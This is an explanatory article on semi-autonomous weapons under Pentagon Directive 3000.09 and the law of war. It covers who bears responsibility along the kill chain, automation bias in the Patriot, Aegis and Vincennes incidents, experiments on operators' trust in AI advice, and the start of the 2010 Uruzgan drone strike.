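# Human operators and command responsibility in semi-autonomous weapon systems

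## What a semi-autonomous weapon is and where people decide

A semi-autonomous weapon, once activated, is meant to strike only targets that a person has selected. It may steer itself, follow a moving vehicle or time its own explosion, but an operator chooses what it hits. The operator is the person who selects the target, operates the weapon or supervises it during an engagement. One example is a missile that homes in on a ship chosen by the crew who fired it. Another is a remotely operated armed drone, the example Human Rights Watch (2023) uses in its review of American policy.

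Because a person selects the target of every such strike, there is always at least one person, and usually several, whose conduct a court or an inquiry can examine. A commander has authority over the operator and over whether and how to use force. Analysts, planners and lawyers prepare the decision. A state trains all of them, buys the weapon and writes the rules. When a strike kills the wrong people, it matters a great deal who made which choice and what they knew at the time, and knowing that a human selected the target is not enough to establish either.

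### The definitions in Directive 3000.09

States have not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Much of the debate uses terms that the Pentagon wrote for its own use in Directive 3000.09, which it issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered a further update.

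The glossary of the Department of Defense's revised directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines three types of weapon in ways that bear on responsibility. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon also selects its own targets, but its design lets a person stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

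| Class | Who selects the target | What a person can do after activation |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator | Varies: a drone pilot can break off, but the crew behind a fire-and-forget missile often cannot |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | Watch, and stop an engagement |
| Autonomous without supervision | The weapon | Possibly nothing |

Weapons are classed as semi-autonomous or autonomous according to who selects the target. The ability to stop the weapon is a separate matter, and a semi-autonomous missile in flight may be harder to stop than an autonomous air-defence gun with a supervisor beside it. Technical sophistication does not determine the class either, since the Congressional Research Service describes the categories as based on the operator's role. A semi-autonomous weapon may find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank those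 the operator has selected, choose when to fire and guide itself to the target, as long as the operator decides which targets to engage.

The same hardware can belong to different classes depending on how it is operated. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a commentary of July 2026, gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. The company has marketed it as a weapon with an operator "on the loop", a supervisor who can intervene. But in a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive described an operator who must approve each engagement, which would make the Altius semi-autonomous in practice. Navies and armies have long run the Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems in modes with different levels of autonomy. Scharre (2023), in *NOTEWORTHY*, his annotated copy of the directive, points out that under the revised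 text a weapon with any autonomous mode no longer counts as purely semi-autonomous for review. Senior officials must approve such a weapon before development and again before fielding, unless it falls under one of the exceptions, which are mostly for defensive systems.

The directive also does not require people to choose the target in every case. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, writes that no American rule requires a human to be "in the loop", although officials often cite one. The Pentagon does require that designs allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the meaning of that phrase remains in dispute.

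### What counts as a specific target group

An operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a group of targets and let the weapon choose among them. The Department of Defense requires the group to be discrete, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla. A class of object, such as every tank of a certain model, does not qualify. The Israeli Harpy, a munition of the early 1990s, circles until it detects an enemy radar and then attacks it. Its user chooses only a kind of target and an area, and the weapon finds the particular radar, so Just Security treats the Harpy as arguably autonomous.

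A group of targets can change after an operator selects it. In an example from the same commentary, aerial reconnaissance spots a formation of tanks and a brigade launches a swarm of drones at it. When the swarm arrives twenty minutes later, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. On one reading, the drones may hunt for them one by one, because the operator selected those tanks and they are still the same tanks. On another, the operator selected a formation that no longer exists, so any drone that searches the area for armour is selecting its own targets. The Pentagon has not specified how tightly bounded a group must be or how long a selection remains valid.

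The second reading seems safer wherever the drones cannot tell the original tanks from others nearby. But the directive allows some uncertainty. It counts a missile that locks on only after launch as semi-autonomous, provided that its users follow procedures which "maximize the probability" that only the selected targets are in view when the seeker switches on. Whether such a missile is semi-autonomous therefore depends partly on the crew's timing and on how empty the surroundings are. If a crew fires it carelessly into a crowded strait, they have selected a target only nominally, because the seeker determines what the missile attacks.

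### A drone that loses its link

Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025, in which quadcopter drones struck airfields deep inside Russia, is a case of terminal guidance, meaning software that steers a weapon through the last part of its flight. By the account in Just Security, operators picked the final target groups by hand on their screens. The drones carried software that could adjust the flight path after the radio signal failed, identify and prioritise targets through the onboard camera, and set off the charge on impact. The account is second-hand and gives no technical detail, so it cannot settle how much the software chose. Simplified to one drone and one parked bomber, a strike of this kind runs as follows:

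1. The operator flies the drone by live video and sees the bomber on the apron.
2. The operator marks it on the screen. In the directive's terms this is target selection, and the software begins to track the marked shape.
3. Jamming, terrain or distance cuts the radio link. The operator's screen goes blank.
4. The software compares each new camera image with the marked bomber and corrects the course.
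5. The drone hits and explodes.

Nobody controls the drone during the fourth step, but it is still a semi-autonomous weapon because a person chose the bomber and the software only finished the approach. If the operator had marked a row of bombers and the software had picked one, the drone would probably still be semi-autonomous, since ranking targets within a selected group is allowed. If smoke hid the row and the drone turned to a fuel truck that nobody had marked, it would no longer count as semi-autonomous, because the software would have selected the target.

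The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required designers to ensure that, if communications failed or degraded, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform would not engage any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. The 2023 version replaces this rule with a general one that applies whatever goes wrong. The weapon must complete its engagement within a time, an area and other limits that match what the commander and operator intended, and if it cannot, it must break off or obtain further operator input. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, notes that the geographic limit is new.

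The 2023 rule does not require the drone to abort merely because it has lost its link to the operator. It may continue towards the marked bomber, but if it loses the bomber, it can only break off, because it cannot receive instructions from the operator. A drone built to look for a new target instead would have an autonomous mode and would need the senior approval described above. The practical change from the 2012 rule is smaller than the missing sentence suggests, because the Pentagon's leadership could already approve weapons outside the standard policy in 2012. However, engineers no longer have a plain instruction to test against. The directive binds only the Department of Defense, not the CIA, which has played an active part in American drone strikes, and it can serve only as a point of comparison for a Ukrainian weapon.

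When a weapon strikes without a data link to its operator, outsiders may be unable to tell who selected the target. A 2021 United Nations report described how forces in Libya used the Turkish Kargu-2 drone against retreating fighters with no data connection between operator and munition. Some analysts concluded that the drone had selected its own targets. The manufacturer disputes this and says a human operates the weapon throughout. Without the drone's records, the wreckage is consistent with both accounts.

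### Who acts along the kill chain

The operator's choice comes late in what militaries call the kill chain, the sequence that runs from finding a possible target to assessing the effects of the strike. American doctrine commonly divides it into find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

An intelligence analyst concludes from drone video, satellite images, intercepted calls or an informant's report that a warehouse is being used to store ammunition. A target planner then compiles a file with the warehouse's exact coordinates, the buildings nearby, a suitable weapon and fuse, and an estimate of how many civilians the blast would reach. A military lawyer checks the file against the law of war and the force's rules of engagement, which are its own orders on when it may fire. The lawyer only advises the commander, who decides whether to authorise the strike, refuse it, send the file back for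 more evidence or attach conditions, such as attacking at night when the street is empty. If the strike is authorised, the operator finds the warehouse on a sensor, checks that the scene matches what the commander approved, and releases the weapon. Afterwards an analyst studies new images to judge the damage, and this assessment is often the first record of any civilian deaths.

Not every strike involves all of these people. A planned attack on a fixed site can take days, whereas a fleeting target leaves minutes, and one officer may fill several roles. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the crew for a typical Ukrainian or Russian drone strike at three to six people: a pilot for each drone, someone who watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to engage. The list includes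 no lawyer and no planner. The crew does any checking itself, or others did it earlier when they wrote the unit's orders.

The Pentagon's definitions fit this division of labour awkwardly. The Department of Defense defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one whose targets an operator selects. In a planned cruise missile strike, however, the sailors who launch the missile usually fire at coordinates that a staff elsewhere has supplied. The person at the controls may not have selected the target and may know very little about why it was chosen.

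### Software that proposes targets

Analysts and planners now use decision-support systems for much of the work they once did by hand. This software sorts intelligence and proposes targets or options but does not release weapons. The best-known American example is the Pentagon's Maven Smart System. Such software can affect a strike more than anything inside the missile does, but it falls outside the weapon definitions.

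The 2023 directive does not apply to autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", an exclusion the 2012 version did not list. If a drone's onboard software draws a box around a truck and suggests the truck as a target to the operator, that function is part of a semi-autonomous weapon, so the directive's requirements for realistic testing and a readable interface apply. Those requirements do not apply to a separate program at headquarters that draws the same box around the same truck, though other Pentagon policies, including its ethical principles for AI, still cover that program.

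CSIS argues that the Pentagon should close this gap by defining an autonomous weapon as any agent, in a munition or in the software that commands one, that can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. This definition would cover software that directs a swarm by itself. It would not clearly cover a decision-support system that gives a person a list of targets, because the person still selects the targets and the system does not engage them. Such systems fall outside the present definition for the same reason.

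However, the list that software gives an operator affects the operator's choice. For example, software might scan 2,000 vehicles and mark 40 as rocket launchers, and the operator might then choose one of the 40. Under the directive, this counts as human selection even if the chosen truck turns out to carry water pipes. But the operator never saw the other 1,960 vehicles, did not set the threshold for marking one, and first saw the truck already labeled "rocket launcher". The directive's definitions cover whether a person chose the target, but not how good the choice was.

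### Three duties and three kinds of blame

The law of war sets standards for that choice, whatever technology is used to make it. Its main rules on attacks are in the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts that it has three basic duties under the law of war.

Distinction means that attackers may aim only at fighters and military objects, not at civilians or civilian buildings, unless the civilians are taking a direct part in the fighting or the military is using the building. Even when the target is lawful, proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage anticipated. This comparison depends on what the attacker could reasonably foresee, so the actual death toll does not by itself determine whether the attack was lawful.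 To apply both rules, attackers must take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose a weapon and time that spare civilians, give a warning where circumstances permit, and call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is wrong.

Losing the radio link most affects the duty to cancel an attack. A drone that flies at 20 metres a second and loses contact 400 metres from its target will fly for 20 seconds during which nobody can stop it. If a bus pulls up beside the target in that time, nobody can cancel the attack. The operator and commander therefore have to consider that possibility before the operator marks the target, and the longer the drone will fly without contact, the emptier the surroundings need to be.

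Verification can fail much earlier in the chain. On the first day of the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that UN and Iranian officials counted at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them under 12. The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Amnesty International found from satellite images that the building was inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. These facts do not establish why the missile struck the school. An inquiry into precautions would need to find out whether anyone in the chain consulted an image recent enough to show the wall, and whether there was time to do so.

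An operator, a commander or a state can be held responsible for such a strike, each under different conditions. To convict an operator of a war crime, a court must find a guilty state of mind, such as the intent to hit civilians. An operator who fires at the wrong coordinates, honestly believing they mark a barracks, ordinarily lacks that state of mind. A commander who orders an unlawful attack is responsible for the order, and may also be liable under the separate doctrine of command responsibility for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. That doctrine applies only if someone has committed a crime. In the case of the scattered tanks, according to Just Security, it is unclear whether or how command responsibility could apply to the commander who approved the original target if the swarm's attack then violated the law.

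Under the law of state responsibility, the acts of a country's armed forces count as the country's own. A state that breaches its duties in an attack owes reparation to the injured side even if no individual goes to prison and investigators never identify which analyst, planner or officer made the mistake.

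## Why supervising operators miss a machine's errors

Whether an operator deserves blame for a wrong strike depends partly on whether a person in that position could have caught the mistake. The best public evidence comes from air defence, where crews have supervised highly automated weapons since the 1980s. The US Army's Patriot, a ground-based missile battery, and Aegis, which has a similar role on US Navy ships, both have a mode in which the system fires at whatever meets set criteria unless a person halts it. In that mode they are operator-supervised autonomous weapons. Both also have modes in which a person must approve each shot, which is much closer to how a semi-autonomous weapon works.

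### Five ways supervision fails

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine does not report. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls the first an error of commission and the second an error of omission. If automation bias is why operators miss a machine's errors, we would expect them to check a machine less the better its record is. A 2016 review cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) is consistent with this. It found that people made significantly more errors of these kinds when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

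Errors of omission are harder to see because a crew that waits for the machine to report a threat has nothing to act on when the machine misses one. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept the Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. According to *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), the battery's computer had run for so long without a restart that it could no longer track missiles precisely.

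Loss of vigilance is a separate problem, because an operator can distrust a machine and still fail to watch it. John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot and similar systems. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) quotes an email from the general commanding Fort Bliss, home of the Army's air-defence school, who described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." If Hawley is right about vigilance, operators should miss more errors late in a long, quiet watch, and a fresh operator with the same training and screen should miss fewer.

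Operators also lose skill when a machine does the work. People who have been out of the control loop are slower to notice something abnormal and to take over, and they may eventually lose basic proficiency. Even an alert operator can therefore be expected to perform well in routine conditions but fail in unusual ones. In a civilian example from the CSET study, the autopilot on Air France Flight 447 shut off when its speed readings became inconsistent, and the crew then stalled the aircraft. The study also cites a flurry of alerts that made the stall hard to recognise, so loss of skill was not the only cause.

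A badly designed screen can mislead even an alert, skilled and sceptical operator. The operator may misread the display even when the machine's output is correct, and different crews would probably make the same mistake with the same equipment. Ding reports that drones have crashed because the buttons for different settings looked alike. He also quotes Hawley on an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army had already spent the money and fielded the interface anyway.

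Sometimes operators miss an error because they have no time to check. If so, the same crew should get the answer right with another minute, and their errors should include both firing on friends and holding fire on enemies. Real accidents usually involve several of these failures at once. Separating them is still useful, because a crew who have forgotten how to do the job by hand will not benefit from a better screen, and shorter watches will not fix a confusing one.

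### The British Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. An American Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the Tornado began its descent, their radar display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They queried the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) system, a radio device that answers with a code, and got no reply. They fired in what they took to be self-defence and killed the pilot and the navigator.

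*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004) reports the RAF board of inquiry's finding that the crew had complied with their rules of engagement. The computer had also worked as its programmers intended. They had based its criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile on the many types available worldwide. This made the criteria very broad, and a descending Tornado that did not answer IFF queries met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and reflected the known threat from Iraq.

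Identification friend or foe (IFF) failed on both the Tornado and the battery. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery could query Mode 4, the encrypted code, but it had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted one that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which may have made those codes harder to get. Without it, the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery, so they saw little of the wider airspace. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was cut off from headquarters, not that the missile fired by itself.

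The crew had about a minute to decide. The board judged that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training focused on generic threats rather than on the ones in Iraq or on recognising false alarms.

Automation bias and lack of time explain this shootdown better than boredom, which does not fit a crew who noticed the track, queried it and acted. The training probably made both the bias and the lack of time worse, because a crew who have learned to fire early will use less of the time they have. The crew's query, which got no reply, was also a weaker check than it looked because it partly repeated the computer's own test. The missing IFF reply was one of the features that had led the computer to classify the track as a missile.

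Accounts differ on how much the machine did alone. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* judges that automation and the speed at which it acted were probably enough on their own to cause the Tornado shootdown. According to the British summary, the crew launched the missile. The CSET study reports that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed a wrongly identified track. If the Tornado shootdown was one of these incidents, a person formally approved the shot.

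### The F-16 and the Navy F/A-18

In another incident of the same campaign, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked an American F-16, which responded by striking the system's radar, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reports that the pilot fired after mistaking the battery for an enemy surface-to-air missile system.

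After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They had batteries keep their launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley describes how this safeguard failed in early April, when electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become available fired. The director either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure.

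There was no ballistic missile. Patriot's newer interceptor, the PAC-3, switches on its own seeker as it approaches the expected target, and this one's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18. The interceptor killed the pilot, Nathan White, who was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004). Hawley has never believed that the launch crew knew for certain they had engaged an aircraft.

The director therefore, in effect, ordered a launch without intending to. Automation bias played some part, since the staff took the false track seriously. But the fatal mistake was about the weapon's state, and more scepticism about the radar would not necessarily have corrected it. The director needed a display or a drilled habit that made it obvious that "ready" meant "fire".

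An Army board later recommended a reprimand for the director, finding that there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. He argues that the crews had done what the Army trained them to do, and that although blame often falls on the nearest operator, the Army had chosen both the operating mode and the training.

### What the investigators found wrong with Patriot

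The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage. The friendly-fire incidents had complicated causes, and the board often lacked the data to determine them, but it identified three shortfalls. Mode 4 IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. The various air-defence systems did not share their data, so a battery could be "very much alone". The operating protocol was "largely automatic", and operators were trained to trust software designed for heavy missile attacks. The board wanted more operator involvement and control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

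Hawley traces the problem to the origin of Patriot's automatic mode, which engineers adapted from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in cluttered airspace where friend and enemy are easier to confuse. Its automatic mode was also mostly all-or-none, with few points at which an operator could influence an engagement under way. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews in its guidance not to use that mode. Crews used it against Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Army came away with great confidence in it.

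Hawley argued in an unpublished 1992 paper against relying on the automatic mode. A technical specialist on the Army's investigation later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003. Hawley is not a neutral source for this account, but the Defense Science Board reached much the same diagnosis of the operating philosophy.

The Army has since added oversight of engagement decisions, and it teaches trainees to question the system's classifications. But courses have not become much longer, and the Army still moves operators to other jobs before they become proficient. Hawley reports that the same kinds of incident still occur when a test departs from its script and operators meet a situation they have never seen. Operators would produce this pattern if they had lost their skills or never had the chance to acquire them.

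### Iran Air 655

Unlike the Patriot crews in the two shootdowns of 2003, who acted on wrong machine output, the crew of USS Vincennes had correct data from its Aegis system when it shot down an airliner on 3 July 1988. The ship, one of the first with Aegis, was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield with both civilian and military traffic. The crew mistook the Airbus for an F-14 fighter, and Captain Will Rogers ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed all 290 people on board.

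According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, the airliner was climbing in a civilian air corridor, but the crew misinterpreted the Aegis data and concluded that it was descending at fighter speed, possibly to attack. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, repeated much of this in public, initially saying that the aircraft had been diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal corridor. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, found that it had been climbing at 400 to 475 miles an hour inside the corridor.

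The CSET study says that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. Press accounts of Fogarty's report support only the narrower claim that its data on altitude, speed and bearing were correct. If CSET is right, the crew overrode the machine's conclusion. If only the narrower claim is right, they misread its data. Both versions are consistent with a misread display, shortage of time and strong expectations, but not with automation bias. The crew had reason to expect an attack, since an Iraqi jet had hit USS Stark the year before and intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend.

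Officials responded as though both the equipment and the people were at fault. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised to change the displays in Aegis cruisers and introduce psychological testing for their operators, but no officer or sailor faced discipline. The file of the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) includes a memorandum telling Central Command to withdraw an administrative censure it had reported.

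Ding thinks that inquiries which examine only the crew's actions begin too late in a system's history. He cites a study of military aviation mishaps in which 70 to 90 percent of the decisions that mattered for safety were made at the concept stage, years before operators used the equipment. The Pentagon usually bought software in a fixed sequence, from requirements to design to testing, so operators saw it only when major changes had become too expensive. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy report, likewise argues that the conditions for overseeing a system are largely fixed once it is in service. Ding accepts that the crews of the Vincennes and the Patriots made errors, but he argues that procurement officials and contractors had made those errors likely. Carlucci's decision to change the displays gives this argument some support.

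### Why most alarms can be false

Even when a classifier is very accurate, most of its alarms are false if real threats are rare. Suppose an air-defence system tracks 10,000 objects, of which 10 are hostile. If it flags 99% of the hostile objects and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, about 100 of its 110 alarms will be false.

| | Hostile | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |
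| Flagged as hostile | 9.9 | 99.9 | 109.8 |
| Not flagged | 0.1 | 9,890.1 | 9,890.2 |

About 10 of the roughly 110 alarms are real, so any given alarm has a 9% chance of being real, even though the maker could truthfully advertise the system as 99% accurate. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would still leave about half the alarms false.

In a training exercise where half of the 10,000 tracks are hostile, the same system flags 4,950 hostile tracks and 50 harmless ones, so 99% of its alarms are real. Operators who rightly learn to trust the alarm in such exercises would be badly wrong to trust it when nearly all the aircraft are friendly. Something like this seems to have happened with Patriot. Its protocols suited heavy missile attacks, but the Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition sorties and nine missile engagements in 30 days, a ratio it rounded to 4,000 to 1.

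Patriot did far better than the invented system. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, 41,000 sorties would have produced 410 false alarms even if a battery had seen each aircraft only once. Patriot made two mistaken engagements and nine correct ones, not counting any false alarms that crews recognised and ignored. But 60 batteries were watching, and the board estimated millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft, so even a tiny error rate could be expected to lead to a death.

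A human check helps less than one might hope. Suppose the operator in the first example rejects 90% of the false alarms and accepts 90% of the real ones. About 10 false alarms and 9 real ones get through, so slightly more than half of the shots still hit the wrong target. Even this estimate assumes that the operator's mistakes are independent of the machine's. That assumption can easily fail, as it did when the crew that shot down the Tornado relied on the same missing IFF reply as the computer.

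### Experiments on automation bias

Accidents cannot show how often operators accept wrong advice, because nobody investigates the occasions when they reject it. Horowitz and Kahn tested this on 9,000 adults in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023, published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024). The participants came from the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan and South Korea, and from cities in China and Russia.

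Participants judged whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and parts of the image obscured. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI or a human analyst, whether that adviser had been extensively tested or was still in training, and whether the recommendation was correct. In a control condition, participants received no recommendation.

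People in the full sample changed their answers more often when they heard that the adviser had undergone extensive testing. Susceptibility to automation bias followed something like the Dunning–Kruger pattern, in which people with a little knowledge are the most overconfident, rather than simply falling as knowledge of AI rose. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered the quiz questions on AI correctly. The data date from 2022, and people have had much more contact with AI tools since then, so the results are best treated as a historical baseline.

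In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran the same experiment at the US Military Academy at West Point. They invited 529 cadets, and 236 completed it. They compared those 236 with the 702 people in the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | West Point cadets, 2025 | Matched public, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer (share of easier AI trials) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
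| Did not follow correct AI advice (share of easier AI trials) | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row is the most useful for judging supervision because it covers only trials in which the AI was wrong and adjusts for age, sex, practice score and attitudes to AI. Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when it was not. How well the adviser had been tested made almost no difference to how often the matched public changed their answers.

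The researchers cautiously suggest that military training and education about AI explain the gap. A simpler possible explanation is a difference in skill. The cadets could mostly do the task, but the group that scored 52% in practice did barely better than guessing, since the task has two answers. People who cannot tell the aircraft apart have little reason to reject advice. Adjusting statistically for practice scores did not remove the gap, which counts against this explanation, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

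The figures for rejecting correct advice need more caution, because they probably include people who were right from the start and kept an answer that the AI had just confirmed. The percentages are based on about as many trials as there were easier trials with AI advice in total. Kahn and her co-authors call the rejection of correct advice "algorithm aversion" and conclude that training which reduces over-trust may do nothing about under-trust. They concede, however, that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer.

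Cadets are also not serving officers. The paper describes its result as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and says that non-commissioned officers and mid- to late-career officers still need testing. The experiment also covers only errors of commission, over about 12 minutes at a computer, with nobody's life at stake. It did not test vigilance during a long watch, the decay of skills over years, or whether operators fail to act when the machine gives no alert.

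### Patriot and Aegis compared

The CSET study compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis, because the two systems offer very similar levels of automation. In both, crews can identify tracks by hand or let the system do it. They can have the system pick out threats for a person to engage, or let it fire unless a person intervenes.

The Army and the Navy used these options differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, and critics faulted the training for emphasising "rote drills" over judgment. The Navy assigns several qualified sailors to identify each track, which they can do by hand even when Aegis is in an autonomous mode. Navy manuals also warn that the equipment fails. On this account, the Army's choices led its crews to trust the machine too much, while the Navy's favoured human judgment. The Navy's best-known disaster happened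 when people under stress misread correct data from the machine.

This suggests that training and organisation affect how crews err and perhaps how often, but the study gives no error rates. It is based on a few accidents over several decades, and a ship at sea faces different traffic from a battery in the desert. The Navy manual it quotes dates from 1991, three years after the Vincennes fired, so the manual cannot show how that crew had trained.

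A crew that distrusts a machine is not necessarily slower to shoot. The same manual advises sailors who get no correct IFF reply to have as many aircraft as possible check the contact, but if time is short, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A Navy crew following that advice might well have fired on the Tornado too.

### What carries over to semi-autonomous weapons

If the operator does nothing, an operator-supervised autonomous weapon fires, but a semi-autonomous one does not. Lapses of attention are therefore most dangerous with supervised autonomous weapons. An inattentive operator of a semi-autonomous weapon will more often fail to attack an enemy than hit a civilian. After release, however, a drone pilot who has stopped watching closely may not see a bus pull up and so may not abort the strike.

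Errors of commission, in which an operator acts on a machine's mistake, carry over to semi-autonomous weapons almost unchanged. A Patriot operator in semi-automatic mode who confirms a track that the computer has mislabelled is in much the same position as a drone operator who accepts a software label on a truck. Both operators select the target, but they may add nothing to the machine's judgment. Hawley writes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated, and the same can be true of a weapon that needs a person's approval for every shot.

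The base-rate arithmetic applies wherever software searches for a few targets among many harmless objects, such as tracks in the sky or vehicles on a road. Planned strikes leave time to look for evidence the software has not used, such as a fresh image or a report from someone on the ground, although Minab also raised questions about over-reliance on software. An operator pursuing a fleeting target may have no more time than the Tornado's attackers had.

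The F/A-18 case is also relevant to missiles that lock on after launch. If the operator's screen is wrong, a missile whose seeker switches on late can attack whatever is in the target area.

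## How remote drone crews reach a decision to strike

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. The crew of a Predator or Reaper, the armed drones that American pilots fly by satellite link, may watch the same people for hours before anyone fires. The extra time does not always prevent mistakes. American crews watched a group of Afghan civilians for nearly four hours in Uruzgan province in 2010, and a man in Kabul for eight hours in 2021, and both times the people watching mistook civilians for enemies.

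### The people behind a drone

The Predator crew in the Uruzgan strike sat together at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. Holder describes their roles in *The centrality of militarised drone operators in militarised drone operations*. The pilot commanded the crew, flew the aircraft and spoke on the radio. The sensor operator controlled the cameras and would have aimed the missile. A mission intelligence coordinator handled the messages that reached the crew through military chat rooms. When a strike looked likely, an off-duty pilot joined them as safety observer to advise on procedure and the rules of engagement. Holder cites an estimate that keeping a Predator or Reaper operating for 24 hours takes 61 people deployed abroad and 149 in the United States.

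Video analysts, known as screeners, watched the same pictures from Hurlburt Field in Florida, but they could not speak to the troops the drone was protecting. They typed a message to the coordinator, who read it aloud to the pilot. The pilot decided what to radio to the joint terminal attack controller (JTAC), the person on the ground who directs aircraft, and the JTAC told the ground force commander. A qualification or a whole message could get lost at any of these steps.

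The ground force commander in Uruzgan was an Army captain. Because he judged that the vehicles posed an imminent threat to his troops, he could order the strike himself. To kill a particular person on the military's target list, he would have needed clearance from higher up.

### How doubts disappeared in Uruzgan

Few drone operations have left such a full public record. Cloud, Moore and Welsh (2011) published the crew's conversations in *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack*, after the Los Angeles Times obtained them through a freedom of information request. Major General Timothy McHale's inquiry gathered some 2,000 pages of evidence. The geographer Derek Gregory uses this evidence to reconstruct the hours before the strike in *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, published on Geographical Imaginations.

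Before dawn on 21 February 2010, a US Special Forces team landed near the village of Khod with about 30 Afghan soldiers and police to look for an explosives factory. Intercepted radio traffic suggested the Taliban were gathering to attack them. The crew of an AC-130 gunship spotted vehicles a few kilometres to the north. At 4.55 the controller told them that "those vehicles are bad" and that he would have to work on getting "enough to engage".

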